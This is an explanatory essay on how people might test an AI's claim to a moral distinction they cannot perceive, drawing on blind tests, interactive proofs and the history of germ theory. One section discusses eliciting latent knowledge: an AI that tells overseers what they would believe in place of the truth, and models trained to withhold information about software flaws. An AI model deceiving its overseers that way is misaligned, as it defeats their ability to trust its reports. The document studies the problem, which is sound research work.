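# Testing an AI's moral distinctions by their checkable consequences

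## What would it mean to test a moral distinction that humans cannot draw?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that learns from data may come to sort cases in ways that its users cannot follow. Often this does little harm, because people can judge the system by its results. For example, they can check a program's predictions of protein shapes without understanding how it makes them. It is harder to judge a system's claim that a difference only it can detect affects what people ought to do. People who dismiss the claim may keep doing something wrong, while those who accept it must rely on the system to decide how to act, because they cannot see the difference themselves.

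One proposal is to test the statement indirectly. The AI starts from a *claimed distinction*, a difference between cases that it says it can draw and that humans cannot. It uses this distinction to predict *checkable consequences*, which are outcomes that humans can observe and judge without grasping the distinction. People who had never seen a microbe could similarly check predictions about disease based on germ theory. The proposal also uses *cross-examination*, which means questioning an AI, or several isolated copies of it, to find answers that cannot all be true.

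### How a machine could have a concept that people lack

Having a concept involves grouping some cases together and keeping others apart. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume that humans and machines group cases differently. Their best-known example is move 37, which AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised experts and AlphaGo won the game, but a surprising move is weak evidence for a new concept, and nobody has yet worked out what general idea lay behind this one.

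Chess provides firmer evidence. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) studied a program that learned chess only by playing against itself. They fed the network positions from its own games and from grandmasters' games, and counted the independent directions in its internal activity, a rough proxy for the number of concepts in play. AlphaZero's games produced only 3 to 5 per cent more directions than the human games: 8,269 against 7,857 in one late layer, and 6,771 against 6,544 in the layer that chooses moves. An earlier study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many human chess concepts can be decoded from the same network, although it was trained without any human games. This evidence suggests that concepts alien to humans are more likely to be a small share of what an AI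 learns than all of it.

Training gives no reason to expect an AI's categories to match human ones perfectly. It adjusts a network's numbers to reduce errors, so it keeps whatever predicts well, whether or not a person could follow it. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that forecasts social change from principles that never refer to any individual's beliefs or wishes. They worry more about mismatches so messy that a person would not recognise the AI's categories as abstractions.

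The case is more speculative for moral concepts. *Meta-ethics and AI* (Lu, 2026) argues that if an AI ever came to derive, act on and revise its own moral principles, its ethics would not originate in evolved empathy or an upbringing, as human ethics does, and that humans and AI might then understand the same ethical framework differently. Lu denies that present language models have any such ethics. But even without one, an AI could apply the ordinary word "wrong" to a grouping that no human makes.

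### Why asking may not help

It is hard to learn what the AI means by asking it, because any description in ordinary words sounds like an idea people already have. Schut and colleagues could not label AlphaZero's concepts without oversimplifying them.

A fluent explanation can also be wrong, or right only for machines. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught a small language model new words. They froze the model, added one invented word, and adjusted only the numbers that represent it until using the word in a request produced a particular kind of reply, such as a single sentence. Then they asked the model what the word meant. For a word trained to produce incorrect answers, the model's explanation mentioned truncated sentences, missing words and "a digital shrug", but not falsehood.

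To check the model's explanations of its trained words, the experimenters put each explanation in place of the word and measured whether the model still behaved the same way. Across seven simple concepts, the trained words closed on average 92 per cent of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the target, and the model's longer explanations closed 83 per cent. For a word that made the model overuse "like", however, the explanation closed only 32 per cent. The model offered "lack" as a synonym for the word that had been trained to produce single-sentence answers. Few people would read "a lack answer" as a request for brevity, but asking for one cut the model's replies from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and it shortened a different model's replies too. The experimenters could grade these results because they knew what they had trained each word to do, but nobody would have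 that knowledge for a distinction that no human can draw.

A distinction that people cannot draw may be merely unexplained, because nobody has yet found the right words, examples or training, or it may lie beyond people even with help. Schut and colleagues tried teaching AlphaZero's chess concepts without words. They gave four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, puzzles based on the concepts, showed them AlphaZero's solutions, and then gave them new puzzles. All four did better on the new puzzles. The largest gain was from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, and the smallest was from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2.

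*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, described the new knowledge as "ultimately not beyond human grasp". That may hold for the concepts the researchers taught. But the sample was tiny, and the players may partly have learned to look for odd moves. The researchers had also kept only concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples, which removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. Many of those may have been familiar ideas or quirks of a single position, but the study cannot show that all of AlphaZero's concepts are teachable, because it selected the ones it taught for teachability.

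Hewitt and colleagues, in their position paper, allow that existing language might be able to describe any concept, if at great length. Christiano and colleagues raise the more worrying possibility that an explanation exists but takes far more computation to produce than the AI needed to learn the concept. When an AI fails to explain a distinction, people can't tell from the failure alone which of these is true. They can test the distinction by its consequences either way, but the answer affects what they do next. If the distinction just hasn't been explained yet, enough teaching could let them check it directly.

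### Where the proposal comes from

The proposal belongs to a line of work on supervising AI systems that know more than their overseers. Christiano and colleagues named one central problem in this work eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. In their example, an AI guards a diamond with machinery too complicated for the owners to follow, and the owners watch through a camera. If the AI can predict what the camera will show after a thief has tampered with it, the AI must in some sense register the tampering. The owners want to train the AI to tell them whether the diamond is still there, but they can grade its answers only in cases simple enough for them to judge. Two kinds of system would get perfect grades. A "direct translator" reports what its own model of the world contains, while a "human simulator" reports what a person watching would believe. Their answers differ only when the thief has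 fooled the humans, which is when the owners need the truth.

Christiano and colleagues considered earlier versions of both halves of the proposal in their 2021 report. One was to let people adopt whatever picture of the world best predicts what happens next, and the other was to penalise an AI whose answers are inconsistent across similar cases. They wrote that the first could fail because the picture that predicts best may not include concepts like "diamond" or "robber", and the second because a dishonest AI can learn to appear consistent.

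The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, saw the core difficulty as mapping an AI's model of the world onto a human's, and was optimistic about making significant progress by the end of 2022. Nearly five years after the report, the problem is still open. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that training on feedback about behaviour alone cannot guarantee an honest AI, even if all the feedback is correct, so long as the grader would err in some situation outside training. If the grader makes learnable mistakes during training, a sufficiently capable AI is certain to end up imitating the grader. The first result does not establish how often training would go wrong. It also does not rule out methods that look inside the system, and *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) collects evidence that a model's internal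 activity contains useful information. Researchers have used that activity to predict whether a statement is true, even when the model's text misleads.

Experiments on the full problem are at an early stage. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) judge that existing models for studying ELK are inadequate, and they train new ones to withhold information about software flaws when the overseer seems not to know the answer.

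Even a solution to ELK in this form would not cover a claimed distinction. Christiano and colleagues consider only straightforward questions that humans understand. Friedl and colleagues assume that humans and AI share one list of variables, and they ask what an honest answer would be if the question concerned a variable that matched nothing in the answerer's model of the world. With a claimed distinction, the human questioner's model is the one that lacks a match.

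### An invented case, and the claims inside it

In a hypothetical case, a nursing home uses an AI to plan care for people with advanced dementia, and the AI compares two morning routines. Both involve the same washing, dressing and breakfast, at the same pace and with the same staff. Nurses, relatives and specialists who watch recordings find no reason to prefer either one. The AI says that only one of the routines has a property it labels K, and that routines with K wrong the residents. It cannot explain K in terms that anyone understands. The residents cannot settle the question, because they can no longer describe how the staff treat them.

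The AI's *descriptive claim* is that K is a real difference between the routines and that it has effects, perhaps on how the residents sleep. Its *moral claim*, that K matters to what the staff ought to do, has two versions. K may matter because of its effects, as a wet floor matters because people slip on it. Or K may matter in itself, as many people think it wrong to mock a resident who will never understand the joke, even if nothing further comes of it.

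To find out whether K is real, the staff can run a *blind classification test*, in which the claimant sorts disguised cases whose identity only the tester knows. The AI could pass that test even if K had no effect on anyone. The claim about effects therefore needs its own checkable consequence, for instance that residents who switch to a K-routine will wake more often at night. If they do, this can support the effects-based version of the moral claim, but only with a *bridge premise*, a moral assumption that links a fact to a moral conclusion. "Avoidable distress is bad" would work if the waking is a sign of distress.

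The claim that K matters in itself is much harder to test. At least on the common view that moral facts have no effects of their own, the residents' nights would go the same way whether or not K wronged them in itself. Cross-examination might still catch the AI contradicting itself about K, and a good record on other questions might give us some reason to believe it.

### Two tools: auxiliary assumptions and Bayes' rule

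Deriving a prediction from a claim requires further beliefs, called *auxiliary assumptions*. The discovery of Neptune, which Friedl and colleagues use as an example of inference to something hidden, depended on such assumptions. Astronomers saw irregularities in the orbit of Uranus and inferred an unseen planet. To calculate its position, they also had to assume that the law of gravitation holds that far from the Sun and that the records of Uranus were accurate. In September 1846, Johann Gottfried Galle found Neptune with a telescope, about one degree from its calculated position. If he had found nothing, astronomers could have decided that the planet didn't exist, or continued to believe in it and dropped one of the assumptions.

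The AI can defend K in the same way. The prediction about waking assumes that the bedside sensors work, that K acts within days, and that the staff changed nothing else along with the routine. If the residents sleep soundly, the AI can say that one of these assumptions was false. A bridge premise is also an auxiliary assumption, but a moral one that no sensor can check.

An effect of K is also not a checkable consequence until instruments can detect it. *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences* (Kaiser, Wu and colleagues, 2024) says that a theory must relate at least two measurable facts to be testable, and notes that general relativity predicted gravitational waves nearly a century before anyone observed them.

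How far a result should move anyone is a matter for Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. Odds of 1 to 4 mean one chance for and four against, a probability of 20 per cent. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a driver puts the odds that her car battery is failing at 1 to 4, and one cold morning the car does not start. A car with a failing battery would fail to start on 60 cold mornings in 100, while a car with a sound battery would fail to start on 5 in 100 because of other faults. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 5, or 12. Multiplying the odds by 12 gives 12 to 4, or 3 to 1, so the probability rises to 75 per cent. If the car had started, the ratio would have been 40 divided by 95, about 0.42, and the probability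 would have dropped to just under 10 per cent.

The figure of 60 in 100 is useful only when compared with the 5. If the car also failed to start on 60 mornings in 100 with a sound battery, the ratio would be 1 and the driver would have learned nothing about the battery. For K, the main concern is how often the residents would wake even if K were not real, which corresponds to the 5. A forecast that some of them will sleep badly would be poor evidence for K, because it would come true in almost any nursing home.

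## How can people who cannot see a difference find out whether it is real?

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste*, borrows a story from *Don Quixote* about two men asked to judge a barrel of old wine. One says it is good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other says the same but tastes iron instead. The onlookers laugh at both, but when they empty the barrel they find an old key at the bottom, tied to a leather thong.

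The onlookers never learned to taste the leather or the iron, but they could check the two men's remarks because each implied something about the barrel that anyone could see. Hume adds that the men's palates would have been just as good if nobody had emptied the barrel, though their skill would have been harder to prove. Likewise, a claimed distinction may be real even if nobody has found a way to test it.

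People who want to test a distinction can't count on finding a key, but they can run a blind classification test. The checkable consequence is that the claimant will sort the cases correctly.

### Eight cups of tea

In *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea* (1956, a reprint of a 1935 chapter), the statistician Ronald Fisher explains how to design such a test. A woman says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first. The experimenter makes eight cups, four each way, and tells her there are four of each. She tastes them in an order set by dice or a table of random numbers, and has to pick out the four with the milk in first.

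She can pick four cups one after another in 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 1,680 ways. The order doesn't matter, and any four cups can be picked in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, so there are 1,680 ÷ 24 = 70 possible sets. Only one set is right, so someone who could not taste the difference would guess correctly about once in 70 tries.

Getting three cups right and one wrong is much weaker evidence. Of the 70 sets, 16 give that result and one is entirely right, so a guesser does at least that well 17 times in 70, or about 24 per cent of the time. With twelve cups, six of each kind, a guesser gets at least five of each kind right 37 times in 924, or 4 per cent. The larger test is fairer to a woman who is usually but not always right.

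These figures hold only if nothing else distinguishes the two groups of cups. If the experimenter had put sugar in every milk-first cup and in none of the others, anyone could separate the groups. Even if the woman had to guess which group was which, she would get all eight cups right in 35 trials out of 70. Fisher points out that the cups can never be otherwise identical, since their thickness varies and the tea cools. Random assignment deals with such differences by making a thick cup as likely to get the milk first as the tea. It does not help with a difference that the experimenter always introduces with the milk, such as the sugar.

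### A proof for someone who cannot check the answer

Fisher's experimenter knows how the two kinds of cup differ because he poured them. *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, a 1991 computer science paper by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, gives a test for someone who does not know whether there is any difference.

Their example uses graphs, which are sets of numbered dots with lines between some of them. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if renumbering the dots of one turns it into the other. Showing the renumbering is an easy way to prove that two graphs are isomorphic. Proving that they are not is harder, because a large graph has far too many renumberings to try, and when the paper appeared nobody knew a short proof that would work for every pair.

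In the protocol, a *prover* with great computing power says that two graphs are not isomorphic. A *verifier* with much less power, who has no reason to trust the prover, checks the claim as follows:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs, and renumbers its dots at random.
2. The verifier sends the scrambled graph to the prover and asks which of the two it came from.
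3. The verifier compares the answer with the coin toss, and rejects the claim if the answer is wrong.

The verifier does this *k* times, with a new coin toss and a new renumbering each time. In the paper's version, the verifier sends all the scrambled graphs at once, which gives the same odds.

If the graphs differ, each scrambled graph matches only one of them, and the prover can always say which. If the prover's claim is false, the graphs differ only in their numbering. For example, each might have three dots in a row, with dot 1 in the middle of the first graph and dot 2 in the middle of the second. After a random renumbering, the middle dot is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, whichever graph the verifier started with. The scrambled graph therefore contains no information about the coin toss, and even a prover with unlimited computing power can't do better than guess.

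The same holds for any two isomorphic graphs. A false claim therefore has at most a 1 in 2 chance of surviving each round. The tosses are independent, so these chances multiply, and the claim's chance of surviving *k* rounds is at most 1 in 2^*k*. That limit is 1 in 1,024 for ten rounds and 1 in 1,048,576 for twenty.

A verifier who follows the rules already knows the correct answer to each question. The prover's answers are therefore convincing evidence that the graphs differ, but the verifier doesn't learn from them where the difference lies. One prover is enough here, although other interactive proofs compare the answers of several isolated provers.

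### Twenty disguised records

The nursing home could run a similar test of K, the property that the AI says only one of the two morning routines has. On each of 20 mornings, a staff member tosses a coin to choose the routine. Someone else then removes the names, dates and voices from the recording, and the AI has to say which routine it shows. The staff can mark the answers against the list of coin tosses without understanding K.

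An AI that guessed would get all 20 right about once in a million tries. If the AI would always be right when K was real, and could only guess when it was not, a perfect score would have a likelihood ratio of about a million. The staff can also allow for mistakes. Suppose the AI says it is right nine times in ten, and they set the pass mark at 18 out of 20. An AI that accurate would pass about 68 per cent of the time and a guesser about 0.02 per cent, so a pass would have a likelihood ratio of roughly 3,400.

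But the AI could also pass the test by detecting something other than K. Renumbering a graph preserves its pattern of connections and hides which of two isomorphic graphs it came from. Nobody can disguise a care record as reliably, because nobody knows which changes would preserve K. The disguise might remove K along with the names, so that the AI would fail even if K were real. It might also leave in some other clue to the routine, since the two routines must differ in some ordinary way to be different routines. For example, staff might open the blinds before washing the resident in one routine and afterward in the other, so that the AI could identify the routine from the light on the wall.

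If the staff put the chance that such a cue has survived at 5 per cent, and the AI would use it to sort every record correctly, then the AI would pass about 5 times in 100 even if K were not real. The likelihood ratio for a perfect score could be no more than about 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20, instead of a million. Using 200 records would rule out lucky guessing but would hardly raise this limit, because the light would be on the wall in all of them.

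The coin tosses protect the test from chance differences such as the weather, which is equally likely to be bad under either routine, but not from differences that are part of the routines. When the staff open the blinds is one such difference, like the sugar in Fisher's tea. The staff could repeat the test, opening the blinds at the same time in both routines. They could also give a simple program only the features that people can name, such as the light and the timing, and see how well it sorts the records. These checks can only rule out explanations that somebody has thought of.

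If the AI fails, it can claim that the disguise did not preserve K. The staff should therefore ask it beforehand whether the disguise preserves K and how often it expects to be right. Fisher notes that a claim never to be wrong is precise enough for one mistake to refute it. If the AI had claimed to be right nine times in ten and then scored 10 out of 20, a guesser would be about 27,000 times more likely to get that score than an AI with the claimed ability. Without a forecast, the AI could more easily describe its ability afterwards as faint or occasional.

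### Looking for a fourth dimension of colour

Researchers have used blind tests to look for people who can see differences that are invisible to almost everyone else. Most people have three types of cone, the eye cells that make colour vision possible. About 6 per cent of men have a mild colour deficiency in which one type responds to different wavelengths than usual. Their mothers can carry genes for both the usual and the altered version, which should give these women four types of cone. *The dimensionality of color vision in carriers of anomalous trichromacy* (Jordan, Deeb and colleagues, 2010) tested whether such women could distinguish colours that look identical to other people.

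To most people, the right mixture of red and green light looks exactly like pure orange. The researchers showed each participant three brief flashes, two of pure orange and one of a red and green mixture, and asked which was the odd one out. After some practice, each participant did 270 trials with different mixtures and brightnesses. In some of these trials, people with ordinary colour vision should have been unable to tell the flashes apart.

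The researchers also tried to remove other cues. The eye's lens bends different colours by different amounts, which might have left a telltale fringe around the mixture, so they covered the edge of the light with a flickering pattern. They played white noise through headphones so that nobody could hear the shutters.

Twenty-five carriers took this test, along with 22 people in comparison groups. One carrier made no errors at any mixture, responded faster than the others, and was just as accurate when she repeated the test two months later. Her result is unlikely to be luck, because even if only ten of the trials were impossible for ordinary eyes, a guesser would have had a 1 in 59,049 chance of getting all ten right.

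In a second test, nine carriers rated how different painted discs looked from one another. The discs came from two sets of paints, chosen so that some pairs would look the same to ordinary eyes but different to people with the altered cone. Four of the nine carriers, but none of the 16 people in the comparison groups, gave ratings that reflected this difference. But three of those four had struggled with some of the mixtures in the flash test. Only one of the study's 24 carriers of the more common deficiency passed every test, although just 18 of them had taken the flash test and nine had rated the discs.

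Most of the carriers showed little sign of using a fourth type of cone. A later article, *What we can learn from nature to restore human vision*, suggests that the brain often fails to turn the extra signal into a new dimension of colour. A failed blind test can therefore mean that a system receives the information but doesn't use it.

Jordan and colleagues knew what difference they were testing for, which is an advantage the nursing home lacks. They had set the wavelengths of the lights themselves and had a theory about who might be able to tell them apart. Genetic tests indicated that the woman who succeeded had the pigments she would need. Even so, the researchers could not be certain how she told the lights apart. She might have had four colour signals at every point in her vision, or a patchwork of areas with different sets of cones. They asked her whether the coloured disc looked patchy,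 and she said no.

### What were the X-ray models detecting?

It has been harder to find out what information some AI models use. In an influential early example, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, 2022) trained image-recognition models to predict patients' self-reported race from medical scans alone. Radiologists generally believed that people could hardly ever do this. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the study's preprint, describes three collections of chest X-rays from more than 240,000 patients in total.

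The researchers measured success by the area under the curve, or AUC, which here is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen Black patient as more likely to be Black than a randomly chosen patient of another race. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1. When Banerjee and colleagues trained models on one collection of chest X-rays and tested them on another, the AUC was between 0.96 and 0.98. The models were therefore not relying only on peculiarities of their training collection.

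Gichoya and colleagues then looked for ordinary cues. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, and diagnoses alone gave at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Removing bone density information from the X-rays made little difference. The models still performed well after the researchers filtered the images so heavily that a person could not make out any anatomy. In most cases, the models did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole. The researchers could not identify the features responsible, though they acknowledged that a combination of known ones might explain part of the result.

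Later studies of heart scans found more ordinary explanations. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* reports that models could predict race from magnetic resonance images of the heart, but mostly by using areas outside it, including fat under the skin and flaws in the image. The models remained accurate even after the researchers removed the heart from the images. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, a study of heart ultrasound, models predicted age and sex well at other institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not carry over well to other institutions. The researchers concluded that the models were probably inferring race from other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

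Neither study settles what the chest X-ray models were using. Other kinds of scan may contain more information than the early results suggested. Gichoya and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.81 for mammograms, but a model in *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* later reached 0.951.

The chest X-ray models passed their test, but the result did not show what they had detected. They could not have detected self-reported race directly, because it depends partly on how people identify themselves and how others see them. They must have used something in the images that tends to go with it. An AI that sorted the care records correctly might similarly be using the name K for something that tends to go with one of the routines.

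### Teaching people to see the difference

People can sometimes learn to draw the distinction themselves. Hume thought a critic who could not perceive a fault might be persuaded by examples in which he could see the same principle at work. Grandmasters scored better after studying AlphaZero's solutions, which suggests that at least some of the program's concepts apply beyond the positions used to teach them. Chess players can also check whether an idea is useful by seeing whether it helps them win.

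The nursing home's staff could study recordings that the AI had labelled and then take the blind test themselves. If they passed, they could try to identify what they had learned to notice, which might turn out to be only the light on the wall.

### What a pass shows

If the staff removed every other cue they could think of and the AI still sorted the records correctly, they would have good reason to believe that it was detecting a real difference they couldn't see. But they wouldn't know what the difference was or whether it affected the residents.

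People who confirmed that a difference was real would still not know whether it mattered morally. Fisher's tea drinker could be right about every cup, but that would not give anyone a duty to pour the milk first. In the X-ray study, the models' success at recognising race was itself a cause for concern. Gichoya and colleagues worried that a medical AI might use this ability in a way that harmed patients, and Banerjee and colleagues warned that radiologists looking at the same images would be unable to tell that this was happening.

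Even in Hume's story, the key confirmed only part of what the two men had said. It showed that they were right about the leather and the iron, but it was no evidence for their other claim, that the wine was good.

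## What did germ theory's predictions prove, and to whom?

A blind test can show that a hidden difference is real. To find out whether it has effects, people have to predict some and see whether they occur. The proposal's model for this is germ theory, which says that living microbes cause infectious diseases. Two of the theory's best-known successes came before anyone had a developed germ theory, and a false rival theory also made accurate predictions. The history is therefore more complicated than the familiar story, in which people who could not see microbes came to believe in them because the theory's predictions came true.

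### Clean hands and clean water

In the 1840s, Vienna's maternity hospital had two clinics, which admitted women on alternate days. Medical students trained in the first and midwives in the second. Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor there, reports in *Etiology, Concept and Prophylaxis of Childbed Fever* that over six years the first clinic's death rate averaged three times the second's. The students also handled corpses, and Semmelweis suspected their hands carried something from the dead to the women giving birth. In 1847 he made them wash in a chlorine solution before entering the ward.

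*Semmelweis. His Life and his Doctrine* (Sinclair, 1909) reports that 459 of the 4,010 women in the first clinic died in 1846, or 11.4 per cent. In 1848, the first full year of hand-washing, 45 of 3,556 died, or 1.3 per cent. Deaths also fell in the midwives' clinic, from 105 of 3,754 (2.8 per cent) to 43 of 3,219 (1.3 per cent), so something else may have helped both clinics. But if the first clinic had improved only in proportion to the midwives' clinic, about 194 women would have died there in 1848 instead of 45.

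Semmelweis thought the students were carrying "decomposing animal organic matter", not microbes. His explanation was wrong or at best incomplete, but he was right that the cause travelled on hands and that chlorine would stop it. The Science History Institute's *Ignaz Semmelweis* reports that he sent his book to leading obstetricians across Europe, but many physicians continued to dismiss handwashing.

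The English doctor John Snow also lacked a full germ theory. In 1849 he suggested that people caught cholera by swallowing "some material" from the waste of the sick, and by 1855 he thought it might be a cell, according to Memorial University's *John Snow and the London Cholera Outbreak of 1854*. He could test the idea because two companies sold Thames water in south London. After the epidemic of 1849, the Lambeth company moved its intake beyond the reach of London's sewage, while the Southwark and Vauxhall company kept drawing water from the dirty stretch of the river.

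When cholera returned in 1854, Snow counted the deaths in the houses that each company supplied and published the results in *On the Mode of Communication of Cholera* (1855). The University of East Anglia's *Snow's "Grand Experiment"* reproduces his table. Southwark and Vauxhall's 40,046 houses had 1,263 deaths, or 315 per 10,000. Lambeth's 26,107 houses had 98 deaths, or 37 per 10,000. Southwark and Vauxhall's rate was more than eight times Lambeth's.

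In some districts the two water companies competed, so neighbours who breathed the same air often drank different water. If foul air caused cholera, as most doctors believed, it should have made little difference which company supplied them. Snow's totals also include districts that only Southwark and Vauxhall served, where other things may have differed. However, in 1849, when both companies' water was dirty, the districts that Lambeth partly supplied had suffered slightly more than those served only by Southwark and Vauxhall. They did better only after Lambeth moved its intake.

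In 1876, the German doctor Robert Koch became the first to prove that a microbe caused a disease, anthrax (Smith, 2005, *Wanted, an Anthrax vaccine*). Snow and Semmelweis had earlier shown only that the water carried a cause of cholera and that unwashed hands carried a cause of childbed fever. Neither man had to know what the cause was for his finding to save lives.

### Pasteur's public trial

In February 1881, the French chemist Louis Pasteur announced that he had made a vaccine against anthrax, a disease that killed large numbers of farm animals. He said he had weakened the bacteria by growing them in air at 42 to 43 degrees Celsius. Hippolyte Rossignol, a vet who doubted the germ theory, challenged him to test the vaccine in public.

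In *Vaccinating for Anthrax on a Large Scale and Successfully*, Pasteur sets out the agreement he made on 28 April with the agricultural society of Melun, near Paris. The society would provide 60 sheep. Pasteur would vaccinate 25 twice, leave 25 unvaccinated, and then inject all 50 with virulent anthrax. The other ten would go untreated as a comparison. The agreement included the prediction that all 25 unvaccinated sheep would die and all 25 vaccinated sheep would survive.

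The society later replaced two of the sheep with goats and added ten cattle. Pasteur had less experience with cattle, so he made a weaker prediction about them. He said the six vaccinated cattle would stay well and the other four would die or at least become very ill.

The trial took place on Rossignol's farm at Pouilly-le-Fort. Pasteur's team gave the vaccinations on 5 and 17 May, and on 31 May they injected virulent anthrax, alternating between vaccinated and unvaccinated animals. When the crowd gathered on 2 June, the 24 vaccinated sheep and the vaccinated goat were healthy. The unvaccinated goat and 21 of the 24 unvaccinated sheep were dead, and the other three died that day. None of the cattle died, but the four unvaccinated ones had large swellings and a fever. *Louis Pasteur*, a history published in 2022, adds that one vaccinated ewe, which was carrying a dead fetus, also died.

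Luck is not a plausible explanation for the result. If the vaccine had done nothing and 25 of the 50 sheep and goats had survived because they were hardy, the chance that the survivors would be exactly the 25 vaccinated animals would be about 1 in 126 trillion. This figure assumes that nobody had put the stronger animals in one group, much as Fisher's odds assumed that nobody had put sugar in the tea. Having a doubter, Rossignol, in charge of the animals made that less likely. *Scrutiny or public spectacle?* (Prabhu, 2026) reports that he chose them himself, made sure that none had been exposed to anthrax, and observed them during and after the injections.

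Rossignol joined in hailing the result as a great victory. By 1894, Prabhu writes, an estimated 3.4 million animals had received the vaccine.

The trial was strong evidence that the injections protected sheep, but weaker evidence of why. Edward Jenner's smallpox vaccine had worked for more than 80 years without a germ theory to explain it. Pasteur's agreement also included a more direct test of the theory. The following May, 25 new sheep would graze where the society had buried the dead ones, and another 25 would graze a few metres away. Pasteur predicted that the first group would catch anthrax from germs that earthworms had brought to the surface, and that the second would stay well. He published his account in 1881, too early to include the outcome.

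### A true prediction with a false account behind it

At Pouilly-le-Fort, Pasteur's team used a different vaccine from the one the crowd had heard about. The historian Gerald Geison, in *The Private Science of Louis Pasteur* (1995), compared Pasteur's laboratory notebooks with his public statements. Smith, who draws on Geison's work, explains that Pasteur's air-weakened vaccine had given inconclusive results in small trials that spring. Charles Chamberland, one of Pasteur's assistants, was getting better results by treating the bacteria with the chemical potassium bichromate. The team used Chamberland's vaccine, and Pasteur let people go on believing that air had weakened the bacteria.

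This mattered to the science as well as to Pasteur's reputation. Pasteur thought that a weakened microbe made an animal immune by living in its body and using up some nutrient that later microbes would need, which a dead microbe could not do. In 1880, when his rival Jean-Joseph Henri Toussaint reported that a killed anthrax vaccine had worked, Pasteur wrote that it "overturns all the ideas I had" about vaccines. Smith says the vaccine used at Pouilly-le-Fort was also dead, but the 2022 history describes its bacteria as weakened. If Smith is right, the trial was evidence against Pasteur's theory of immunity, though many in the crowd must have thought it confirmed that theory.

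The secrecy also made later failures harder to interpret. When vets in Turin tried the vaccine that Pasteur had sent them, it did not protect their sheep. Pasteur replied that they had tested it with blood from an animal that had been dead for more than a day, and so had injected other germs along with the anthrax. He kept his claim about the vaccine and rejected an auxiliary assumption, that the test injection contained only anthrax. He may have been right. But Koch complained that Pasteur had published too little about his vaccines for anyone to repeat the work, and without those details outsiders could not easily tell whether the vaccine or the vets were at fault.

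The nursing home could face the same problem. Suppose the AI predicts that residents who switch to a K-routine will wake more often at night, and they do. The AI might have based its forecast on something ordinary, such as how early the staff open the blinds, and then credited K. The staff would have good evidence that the AI can predict the residents' sleep, but much weaker evidence that its explanation is true. Pasteur's notebooks eventually revealed what he had done, but an AI's written reasoning may be a less reliable record of how it reached its forecast.

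### An accurate law from a false theory

Pasteur at least had the right general theory of anthrax. William Farr, who was in charge of statistics at Britain's General Register Office, made accurate predictions about cholera from a wrong theory.

Farr held the *zymotic theory*, the most developed version of the view that bad air causes disease. It held that rotting matter gives off a poison, or miasma, which people breathe in and which sets off a process like fermentation in their blood. The poison should thin out as it rises, so people on higher ground should be safer. In a report of 1852, Farr put this into a formula:

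*c* = *c′* × (*e′* + *a*) / (*e* + *a*)

Here *e* is a district's height above the Thames at high water and *c* is its death rate from cholera. For a higher district, the height and death rate are *e′* and *c′*, and *a* is a constant. As an invented example, suppose *a* is 10 feet and a district at 90 feet has 20 deaths per 10,000 people. A district at 10 feet should then have 20 × (90 + 10) / (10 + 10), or 100 deaths per 10,000.

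Tulodziecki (2017) reports in *Against Selective Realism(s)* that Farr compared the law's results with the London deaths and found remarkable agreement. He then checked the law against smaller districts within the city, and it held there too. In Liverpool, the medical officer William Duncan grouped his districts by height and found the same pattern. Farr's first result is the least impressive of the three, because the theory did not fix the value of *a* and he could choose one that fitted. Duncan's is harder to dismiss because it came from another city.

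The zymotic theory had other successes. It implied that the unhealthiest districts should have the most decaying matter in their air. The chemist Robert Angus Smith washed samples of Manchester's air in distilled water and measured the organic material the water picked up. Tulodziecki reports that some parts of town had about 22 times as much as others, and that the districts with the most had the highest death rates.

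According to Eyler, in *The changing assessments of John Snow's and William Farr's cholera studies*, people at the time regarded Farr's research as definitive and Snow's as ingenious but flawed. They thought Snow relied too boldly on analogy and ignored evidence that didn't suit him, whereas Farr had a mathematical law. The official inquiry into the 1854 epidemic blamed the air more than the water, though it admitted that the two were often hard to separate. Paneth, Vinten-Johansen and colleagues (1998), in *A Rivalry of Foulness*, quote its observation that where one was impure, the other usually was too.

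### Which part of a theory does a success support?

*Scientific realists* think that the success of our best theories is good evidence that those theories are at least roughly true. They are most impressed by novel predictions, meaning predictions of facts that scientists did not use in building the theory, because it would be a strange coincidence if a false theory kept getting those right. Tulodziecki argues that the zymotic theory, which was false, kept making correct novel predictions.

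Most realists today would answer that a success supports only part of a theory, as Alai (2024) notes in *Second-level evidence for future-proof science?*. In 2013 the philosopher Peter Vickers proposed a strict version, in which a successful prediction supports only the assumptions needed to derive it, and only in the weakest form that suffices. For example, an engineer might predict that a lift won't move because the passengers are 50 kilograms too heavy. If it doesn't move, that supports the claim that they are too heavy, but not the figure of 50.

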